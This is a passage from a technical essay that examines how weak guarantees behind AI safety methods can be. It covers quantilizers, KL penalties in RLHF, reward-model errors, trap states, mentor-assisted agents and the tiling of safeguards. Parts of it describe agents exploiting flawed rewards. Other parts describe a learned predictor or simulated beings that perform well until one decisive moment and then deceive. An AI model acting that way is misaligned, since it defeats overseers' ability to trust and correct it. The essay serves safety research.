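This kind of guarantee doesn't cover actions that never occur in the demonstrations, because the average over the demonstrations doesn't limit the hidden losses from those actions. If the options form a continuum, such as steering angles, each exact option has a base probability of zero, so any method that always picks one option has no guaranteed minimum result, even if it is designed to balance a high score against similarity to the demonstrations.

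Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but its score was how far it leaned forward. In another, a virtual pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited the flaw in all three games and got worse true results than the quantilizers. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

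Only Pinball, of the three games, met the theorem's conditions, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help. One reason may be that these agents were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations. They only approximated a quantilizer, and a network that copies a player imperfectly can do things the player never did.

The bound can also answer an impossibility result. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward may be wrong in some states. In their example, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They prove that if any pattern of errors is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This is because every true reward function has a mirror image, in which good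 states are bad and bad states are good. A different pattern of errors makes the two look identical to the agent, so whatever it gains under one it loses under the other.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. Suppose there are 10,000 states, of which at most 100 are corrupt, and that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent can reach any state and stay there. If it maximizes the observed reward, it may end up in the shower and earn nothing. It could instead pick at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9. At least 1,000 states have a true reward that high, so even if all 100 corrupt states also appear to qualify, they make up only 1 in 11 candidates. The agent's average true reward is at least about 0.82. With a stricter threshold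 of 0.99, the corrupt states could be half of the candidates. The reply works because the agent accepts observed rewards well below the maximum, and only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Twenty choices in a row

When an agent selects repeatedly, the density ratios multiply. Suppose an agent makes twenty choices, each between two actions that the base policy would take with equal probability, and always takes the higher-scoring one. In each choice, the agent acts as a quantilizer with q = 1/2. Any particular sequence of twenty actions has a probability of about one in a million under the base policy, but the agent carries out one such sequence with certainty. M for the whole sequence is therefore 2^20, or 1,048,576. If a disaster has a base probability of one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

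The risk is much lower if disasters come from single actions. Suppose that in every state the agent can reach, the base policy takes a disastrous action with a probability of at most one in a million. Selection at most doubles that probability each time, so over twenty choices the risk is at most 40 in a million. Like the output filter in step two, this bound doesn't cover actions that do harm only in combination, such as copying a file, changing a password and closing an account, which together lock a company out of its own systems.

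Taylor recognized the problem, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to select only once, among complete plans, which keeps M at 1/q however long the plan is but requires the agent to generate and score whole plans in advance. Another is to limit how often the agent visits each state compared with the base policy. If the hidden cost depends only on the states visited, and the environment is finite and fully known, a polynomial-time method can find the policy with the best guarantee. Neither remedy helps much if the base policy almost never produces a plan good enough to use.

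### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

One objection to quantilizers is that they are equivalent to full optimizers whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. For a q of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits. The argument takes the base distribution to be random computer programs, each of which describes a strategy, and has two halves:

1. Any strategy with an n-bit description makes up a share of at least 2^(−n−c) of the base distribution, for some constant c. A quantilizer with that q therefore scores at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
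2. A pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of strategies that is as good as a random sample. A few times 2^n entries almost certainly include one from the top 2^(−n), and its number takes only about n bits to write down. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits of output can therefore score as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n).

If the objection is right, the many safety researchers who already doubt that limiting a powerful system's output would make it safe should doubt quantilizers as well.

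The best reply is that safety depends mostly on the base distribution. "Write a program that maximizes this score and run it" is a short instruction, so it is fairly common among random programs, but it can be extremely rare if the base distribution consists of things a careful person might do. MIRI makes this point in answer to a related worry, that an agent content with a good score might build a maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if its base distribution gives that action a very low probability.

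The constant c also matters in practice. If c is 20 bits, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion before the argument shows that it matches a ten-bit optimizer. The equivalence also covers only scores, so two agents with the same average score can pose very different risks, depending on which high-scoring actions they take.

The objection still holds for a designer who uses random programs, or random actions in a rich environment, as the base distribution. Ten bits of selection may then be enough to find something dangerous, because p was never small. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build. One practical obstacle is that the simplest way to pick from the top one-billionth of human plans is to sample about a billion of them.

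### A limit on KL divergence

Developers of language models seldom limit the density ratio. They more often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the density ratio's logarithm under the selected distribution:

D = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)), summed over all outcomes x.

With natural logarithms, D is measured in nats, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, KL divergence is commonly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response, and then train the language model to get high predicted ratings. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, where the reward model's predictions should be most accurate.

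D also limits how likely a rare event can become. Let A be an event with probability p under P and a under Q:

1. Sorting the outcomes into just two groups, A and everything else, can't increase the divergence. So D ≥ a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).
2. The right-hand side equals a ln(1/p) + (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − p)) − H, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. The middle term is never negative, and H is at most ln 2.
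3. So D ≥ a ln(1/p) − ln 2, which rearranges to

Q(A) ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

Best-of-1,000 sampling has a D of about 5.9 nats. The table compares what follows from knowing that M is 1,000 with what follows from knowing only that D is 5.9.

| Risk under the base distribution | Bound from M = 1,000 | Bound from D = 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000000001 | 0.24 |

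Making disasters a million times rarer lowers the first bound by a factor of a million but only halves the second. A policy can reach the figure of 0.48. If it raises the probability of disaster from one in a million to about 48% and scales down the probability of every other outcome evenly, its KL divergence from the base is about 5.9 nats. So two policies with the same divergence from the base can have risks that differ by a factor of almost 500.

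To keep the risk at or below 1 in 1,000 with a KL limit alone, D must be no more than about 0.006 nats, a thousandth of the figure for best-of-1,000. This limit comes from the inequality in the first step, because the ln 2 in the simplified formula means it never gives less than 5% for this p. The divergence is a weak constraint because it averages over Q. A disaster that becomes a thousand times more likely, but still happens only once in a thousand runs, adds very little to the average.

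A reader should also check whether a quoted KL figure is per step or in total, because per-step divergences add up over a sequence. A model that diverges from its base by an average of 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word) diverges by 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. If p is one in a million, the bound is then 0.77.

It is sometimes possible to do better by looking at the ratios themselves. For any M,

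Q(A) ≤ M · p + Pr[density ratio above M], with the probability taken under Q.

The first term covers the outcomes in A with ratios up to M, and the second covers the rest. Suppose someone draws 3,000 outputs from the trained model, computes each one's probability under both models, and finds no ratio above 100. With 95% confidence, ratios above 100 then occur at most about once in 1,000 outputs, so for a p of one in a million, the risk is at most about 0.0011. This is far below 0.48, but the method requires the model to behave the same way during the check as it does later. It also works only if ratios are mostly small, and even a harmless change of style can produce enormous ratios over a long text.

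### Proxies with heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can also fail to keep a proxy useful. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. Their results depend on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed quantity, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

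If the proxy reward has heavy tails under the base policy, Kwa and colleagues prove that policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The construction raises the probability of a reward above a large threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

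For example, let c be 10 and compare two reward distributions. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

The average reward rises by at least about 10 in every case. With a heavy tail, the policy can get this increase with almost no selection by exploiting very rare, very large errors. With a light tail, it needs about as many nats of selection as it gains in reward.

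If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base has almost the same true utility, even if its proxy reward is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law from step three. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence would keep growing, which could allow true utility to improve.

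The paper also proves that the KL penalty works under certain conditions. Suppose the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, the proxy's distribution is continuous, and true utility has no upper limit. Then the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

Limiting the density ratio doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the selected outcomes falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises, because extremely high scores are almost always due to extreme errors. A quantilizer with a very small q would then have a risk of up to p/q and achieve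 almost no more true utility on average than the base distribution.

Whether the error is independent of true utility also matters. In one of their examples, true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outcomes more than one standard deviation from average, and has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of true utility, and both distributions have light tails. But a score of 10 requires either an outcome ten standard deviations above average or an ordinary outcome with an error of about 9 or 10, which is about five standard deviations. The ordinary outcome is far more likely, so strong selection for the score again produces ordinary outcomes.

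Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its rewards for random token strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for strings with very high rewards. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in average reward with a KL divergence of about 13 nats, which is far too much divergence for the exploit to matter.

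The evidence is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and later reward models may have different errors. Earlier experiments also found that optimizing strongly for a reward model's score eventually makes the true results worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and utility are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

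Capping the reward removes its heavy tails, but it can create a new problem if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a share-trading agent whose reward is capped in both directions has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model on responses from the base model and report its average error. That average can hide the problem from the million-plans example. If the reward model's only mistake is to give a reward of 1 instead of 0 to a response that the base model produces one time in a million, its root-mean-square error is 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the predicted reward may choose that response every time.

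The density ratio limits how much selection can increase a low average error. Let ε² be the mean squared error under the base distribution, and let C be the average density ratio under the selected distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error after selection is at most √(C · ε²), or about 0.03 for best-of-1,000 sampling with an ε of 0.001. The error can be close to that size if the reward model is wrong by about 0.03 on one response in a thousand, since best-of-1,000 sampling has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such response. By the same inequality, a rare event with probability p under the base distribution has probability at most √(C · p) after selection. With a C of 1,000 and a p of one in a million, this bound is about 0.03, between the bounds of 0.001 from the maximum ratio and 0.48 from the KL divergence.

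*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses C to analyse how well a system can do with an imperfect reward model. The paper compares the system with a better policy and uses C to measure how well the base model covers that policy, meaning how often the base model produces the responses the better policy would give. Here C is the average density ratio of the better policy to the base model, so a low C means good coverage. If the better policy picks at random from the best 1% of the base model's responses, C is 100.

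Coverage matters because the density-ratio bound applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If the base model produces an excellent answer once in a billion tries, best-of-1,000 sampling finds it at most once in a million. A limit on selection is useful only if good outcomes are common enough to be found under that limit and disasters are rare enough to stay unlikely.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below

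¼ · √(C · ε²)

against every policy with average density ratio up to C, if all it knows about the reward model is its mean squared error (the theorem requires C to be at least 16). For a C of 1,600 and an ε of 0.01, this is 0.1, or ten times the typical error. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is about the true reward.

For best-of-N sampling, they prove an upper bound on regret with two parts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

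C/N + √(N · ε²).

As N grows, the first part falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second part rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. With a C of 10 and an ε of 0.001, the bound falls from about 0.11 at N = 100 to 0.04 at N = 1,000, then rises to 0.10 at N = 10,000 and to 1 at a million. Even the best N gives a regret well above the theoretical limit, which is on the order of √(C · ε²), or about 0.003. Huang and colleagues show that this gap is real for some problems, and that best-of-N comes close to the limit only under a stricter condition, which bounds the better policy's maximum density ratio instead of its average.

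Another algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the limit up to a constant factor. It draws N responses and uses their predicted rewards to set a threshold λ. It then draws new responses, rejects any that score below λ, and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to (predicted reward − λ)/β, where β controls how cautious the algorithm is. This is close to a quantilizer, but it gives more weight to higher-scoring responses. It approximates the best policy under a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average density ratio just as the KL divergence depends on the average logarithm of that ratio.

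The choice of penalty greatly affects the risk of rare disasters. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01, the ideal policy under the chi-squared penalty has a maximum density ratio of about 100, so a disaster with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000 under that policy. The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by e^(reward/β), so with the same β its density ratio can be as high as e^100 if the base probabilities allow it. Huang and colleagues note that the KL version can also fail to achieve the best possible regret, whatever the value of β.

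The guarantee requires a known limit on the reward model's squared error for the specific prompt. This is demanding because a reward model that is accurate on average over many prompts may be badly wrong on a few. The best β also depends on both C and ε, which developers seldom know. But because β alone limits the selection, drawing more samples can't push the regret above the guaranteed level. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling first rose with N and then fell, even as the predicted reward kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

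## Step five: check whether mistakes can be undone

An average over time gives one fatal error almost no weight. The fifth step is to look for traps, which are states with little or no reward that an agent can't leave, and to check how useful the guarantee still is if the agent enters one.

### Two doors

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot go back, and nothing shows which door is which.

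If the agent takes the left door with probability p, its regret is 1 − p when Heaven is on the left and p when Heaven is on the right. One of these is at least 1/2, so no agent can guarantee a regret below 1/2. A longer run reduced the average regret in the two-expert problem of step one, but it has no effect here because only the first decision matters.

According to Plaut and colleagues, researchers can avoid the problem in three ways: telling the agent in advance what is dangerous, letting it ask for help, or assuming that it can recover from every error. Most of the theory relies on the last assumption, for example by resetting the agent regularly or requiring that it can get from any state to any other.

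Measuring regret from the agent's current state makes the same assumption less obviously. Suppose the agent picks the wrong door and spends 10,000 steps in Hell. Compared with a policy that picked the other door, it has lost 10,000 out of a possible 10,000. But if we measure regret at each step by how much better the best policy could do from there, it is 1 at the first step and 0 at the other 9,999, for an average of 0.0001.

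### Optimal from here on

The two usual asymptotic standards measure regret in this second way. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its regret from time t onwards goes to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the running average of that regret does. Lattimore and Hutter, who defined both standards, acknowledged that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately entered a "hell" it could not escape, because no policy does better from there. They thought this was probably unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

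Even this forgiving standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable deterministic environment when the discounting is also computable. Suppose "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" always earns 0. After some point, a strongly optimal policy must never choose "down" for a long stretch. Now suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but a long enough stretch of "down" afterwards permanently raises the reward for "down" to 1. The policy never chooses "down" for long enough to trigger this change, so it gets at most 1/2. Always choosing "down" is worth at least 3/4, so the policy's regret never falls below 1/4.

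Inq, an agent introduced by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, is nevertheless strongly optimal, even in environments that involve chance. Inq assigns a probability to every computable environment and considers exploratory expeditions of every length. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to follow that expedition. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero.

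The earlier proof doesn't apply to Inq because Inq randomizes. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops. A deterministic policy can't do this, and anyone who knows the policy can place a reward that can be reached only through a stretch of exploration the policy will never carry out. Inq's guarantee is therefore a for-each guarantee, like those in step one.

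Inq also needs discounting with a bounded horizon, meaning that rewards more than some fixed number of steps ahead always have little weight. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's negative results, the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), so an agent at step t gives half its weight to rewards at least t steps away. The plans it has to test therefore get longer over time.

| Policy | Discounting | Result |
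|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Any computable kind | No policy is strongly optimal |
| Deterministic and computable | Any kind | No policy is weakly optimal |
| Deterministic | Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) | No policy is weakly optimal |
| Randomized and incomputable | Geometric | Lattimore and Hutter's policy is weakly optimal in deterministic environments |
| Randomized and incomputable | Bounded horizon | Inq is strongly optimal |

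The positive results may also take a very long time to apply. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy explores in bursts of random actions that last about log t steps, and the proof relies on these bursts eventually becoming longer than the agent's horizon. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.99, about 1% of the weight is on rewards more than 460 steps away. The bursts don't reach 460 steps until the policy has taken more than 10^138 steps.

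### An agent that tries everything

Asymptotic optimality is a reason to worry about traps, because an agent that achieves it has to keep taking risks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, under what they call the No Heaven Assumption, which requires that, in the long run, the agent's value stays some distance below the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

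The proof depends on a "try everything" lemma. If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will follow any given computable plan from that situation, for any given number of steps, infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the agent tries some plan five times and never again. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both, so it never makes the sixth attempt in either. In the second environment it never gets the maximum reward that attempt would bring, so its regret doesn't go to zero and it isn't strongly optimal. The lemma also holds for weakly optimal agents if the situation recurs during a positive share of all steps.

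Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some computable plan has at least a fixed probability ε > 0 of causing it within a fixed number of steps when started from a recurring situation. The agent follows this plan infinitely often. The chance that n separate attempts all fail to cause the event is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

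One such event is the agent's own destruction. A strongly optimal agent therefore either is destroyed or loses every means of destroying itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that incapacitation would severely limit what an advanced agent could do in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm.

Inq and the other two asymptotically optimal agents in the paper try everything whether or not the No Heaven Assumption holds. The assumption therefore limits this result less than the requirement that the agent be optimal in every computable environment, including strange ones where Heaven begins at the sixth attempt. A designer who can rule out such environments can build an agent that stops trying. Ruling them out takes prior knowledge about the world, which the asymptotic guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

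"Incapacitated" is also a harsh word for some of the agents it covers. An agent counts as incapacitated if overseers block every route to its destruction, even if it can do everything anyone wants from it. Cohen and colleagues compare this protection to the way parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will always give 0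 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. It may miss large rewards as a result, but it also stops taking the risk of exploring.

### A lever that kills one time in a hundred

Suppose each pull of a lever has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, but the lever might start paying out at some point. If the agent pulls it at step t with probability 1/t, independently each time, the expected number of pulls is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

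The agent's eventual destruction can be a long way off. In the first million steps, the agent would pull the lever about 14 times on average, with a 13% risk of destruction. The risk reaches 50% only after about 7 × 10^29 steps, which would take some 22 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Anything that faces the same small risk every year is also certain to be destroyed eventually, so a probability of 1 over unlimited time is little help in estimating the danger within a working lifetime. That estimate requires the rate of exploration and the risk of each attempt.

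If the agent instead pulls the lever with probability 1/t² at step t, the expected number of pulls over all time is π²/6, or about 1.64, and the total risk is at most about 1.6%. But the pulls eventually stop, and the chance of even one after step 100 is about 1%. If the lever starts giving reward at step 101, the agent will probably never find out.

No other schedule of independent pulls avoids this choice. If the pull probabilities add up to a finite number, the agent eventually stops pulling and may miss a change. If they add up to infinity, the agent is certain to be destroyed.

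### Agents that ask for help

Someone who knows what is behind the doors can give the agent the information it lacks. Cohen and colleagues use this idea in an agent called Mentee, which resembles Inq but explores by letting a mentor choose the next action. Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor the more it expects to learn about the mentor's policy and the environment. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

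In another experiment, Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps and did better than Inq, two weakly optimal agents and the mentor.

Mentee's guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and if Mentee is already in a trap, the mentor does no better. Cohen and colleagues accept that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a false belief.

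Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, addresses that danger. It considers a set of environments that are plausible given its experience and chooses the policy with the best result in the worst of them, much as the courier in step three chose a route. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about which environments the agent considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent with high probability never causes an event of a given kind that has not happened before. This guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it protects against traps, but it applies to welcome novelties as well as harmful ones. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent's guarantee about reward is again measured from wherever the agent has ended up.

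Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) gives a guarantee on reward that counts past errors. The mentor must never take a dangerous action and must always have some chance of taking the best one. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. It can therefore outperform a mentor who seldom makes the best choice. If the mentor picks the best action one time in a hundred, about 460 demonstrations in the same state give the agent a 99% chance of seeing it. This works only if there are finitely many states and the agent keeps returning to them. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

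*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the requirement of finitely many states and begins with safety alone. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The average payoff can be high even when this product is close to zero. With a 1 in 1,000 risk in each of 10,000 rounds, the average payoff is 0.999, but the chance of surviving all the rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

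Asking a mentor for help is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their positive result needs two further assumptions.

The assumption they call local generalization is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, there must be a constant L such that

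|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If L is 0.1, using advice from a situation 0.01 away adds at most a 1 in 1,000 risk. The agent doesn't need to know L. It asks for advice in unfamiliar situations and otherwise follows what it has learned.

The mentor's policy must also come from a class that the agent could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe. A class qualifies if an adversary can force a learner to make only a limited number of mistakes. It also qualifies if it has a finite VC dimension, as in step three's backdoor game, and the density ratio between the situations that arise and a uniform distribution is limited. Under these conditions, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its total added risk of catastrophe go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

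In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Like policy regret in step one, their measure lets the agent and the mentor each live with the consequences of their own actions, so an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would not is charged for every step it spends there. If n numbers describe each state, the regret bound grows with the number of steps T as

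T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Average regret therefore goes to zero, but very slowly when n is large. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps when n is 1, but only after 10^22 steps when n is 10, which would take about 300 trillion years at one step per second.

This escapes the two-door problem for someone who wants an agent that is about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% lifetime risk of catastrophe, the agent still has a risk of about 5%. The guarantee also depends on how the agent measures similarity. If two situations look almost the same but require opposite actions, L has to be very large, and advice for one can be fatal in the other. An adversary from step three would look for such pairs.

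### A limit on total error

A bound on the total error over all time seems safer than a bound on the average, but it may not say when the errors occur. Ray Solomonoff proved such a bound in 1978 for a predictor that uses the universal distribution from step two. Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, and the predictor states the probability that the next bit is a 1. Then, adding up over all time,

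total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2,

where the error is the difference between the stated and the true probability, and K(μ) is the length of μ's shortest program in bits. For a 1,000-bit environment, the total is at most about 347. Over ten billion predictions, the average squared error is then no more than 0.000000035. But if one of those predictions decides whether to open a valve at a chemical plant, the bound allows the predictor to be almost completely wrong about that one.

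Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that something might deliberately choose the moment. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Short programs can simulate whole universes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a simple one in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. These beings could work out that their universe has a short program, and therefore some weight in the universal distribution. They might also realize that someone in another universe is using that distribution to make important decisions.
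3. To gain influence there, they could take control of the part of their own universe that the program outputs, and make it match the data that the other universe's predictor receives.
4. Their program would then predict well and keep its weight. At an important moment, the beings could change the output to bring about a decision they want.

An honest program has to simulate the predictor's universe and then specify where in it the data come from, which may take many bits. Xu argues that the beings have an advantage because they can concentrate on the few places where someone uses the universal distribution to make an important decision.

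For example, suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and the manipulated one has 980. If both fit the data so far, the manipulated program has about a million times the weight. When the two first disagree, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million. The mistake adds about 1 to the total squared error, out of the 347 allowed. The manipulated program then loses its weight, and the predictor follows the honest one.

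One objection is that a program that predicts well and later deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that nobody has to write the deception into the program, because the simulated beings come up with it themselves. Another objection is that beings with different goals would cancel each other out. Xu suggests that 100 equally influential universes could each choose to act with 1% probability, so that they seldom interfere with each other.

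*Am I Confused About the Malign Universal Prior Argument* raises a more basic problem. The universal distribution is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe can't use it or simulate anyone who does. They also can't directly see which part of their universe the program outputs.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) no longer finds an obvious logical flaw in the argument, after previously rejecting it. A Solomonoff-style predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world, so it gives a low probability to its data coming from a robot rather than from, say, the inside of a star. A hypothesis about beings who seek out decision-makers gives this a higher probability. But Wyeth still guesses that the universal distribution isn't malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple and produce life fairly early, and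 its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they can never visit. The hypothesis would also lose probability as important moments passed without interference.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal distribution isn't essential to the argument. The weakness in the error bound doesn't depend on simulated universes either. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter cites the bound as a reason to be confident in a computable version of the predictor. Another replies that a learned subprogram with its own goals could predict very well on average and save its few errors for when they serve those goals. The bound limits how often this can happen, but that doesn't help much if a single error is enough to do the damage.

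### When average performance is enough

Average performance is enough if any small number of decisions matters little. Christiano calls this the low-stakes setting in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). In this setting, developers must be able to notice bad behaviour, collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. An AI system makes T decisions, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes account of new data. The largest difference that any single decision can make is ρ. To calculate ρ, one assumes that the system behaves well after that decision, so that any remaining loss is permanent. The goal is for the system's total result to fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than about

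ρ · k · √T.

Suppose a trading system makes a million decisions, each of which can gain or lose at most $1,000, and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound is $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion at stake. If a single decision could lose the entire $1 billion, ρ would be a million times larger and the bound would be $10 trillion, which guarantees nothing. Traps make ρ as large as everything the agent could lose, so they raise this bound even though they disappear from an average.

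The bound also needs a measure of success that is right on average, which Christiano regards as the main difficulty. The standard proof covers only convex training problems, a mathematically simple kind. Training a neural network is not convex, although Christiano expects it to behave similarly.

A small ρ doesn't make a system safe if people can't tell good decisions from bad ones. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous harm there, because people might not understand any of the steps well enough to object.

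## Step six: put the weaker guarantee to its intended use

A weaker guarantee can pass the first five checks and still be too weak for the stronger one's intended use. The last step is to substitute it into the argument that relied on the stronger guarantee and check whether the conclusion still follows.

A good test case is an agent deciding whether to trust a successor, which may be a new machine or a modified version of itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them later, so they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. This matters for safety because a safeguard is of little use if later versions of the system remove it. The successor may also be more capable than its maker, which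 then can't predict the successor's individual decisions and needs some general reason to trust them.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) describes an obstacle for agents that rely on formal proof. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. A considers building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A knows that B will take only actions that T proves safe. But to approve B, A must be able to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe" for every action B might take. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that this blanket approval makes delegation harder than accepting a single judgement.

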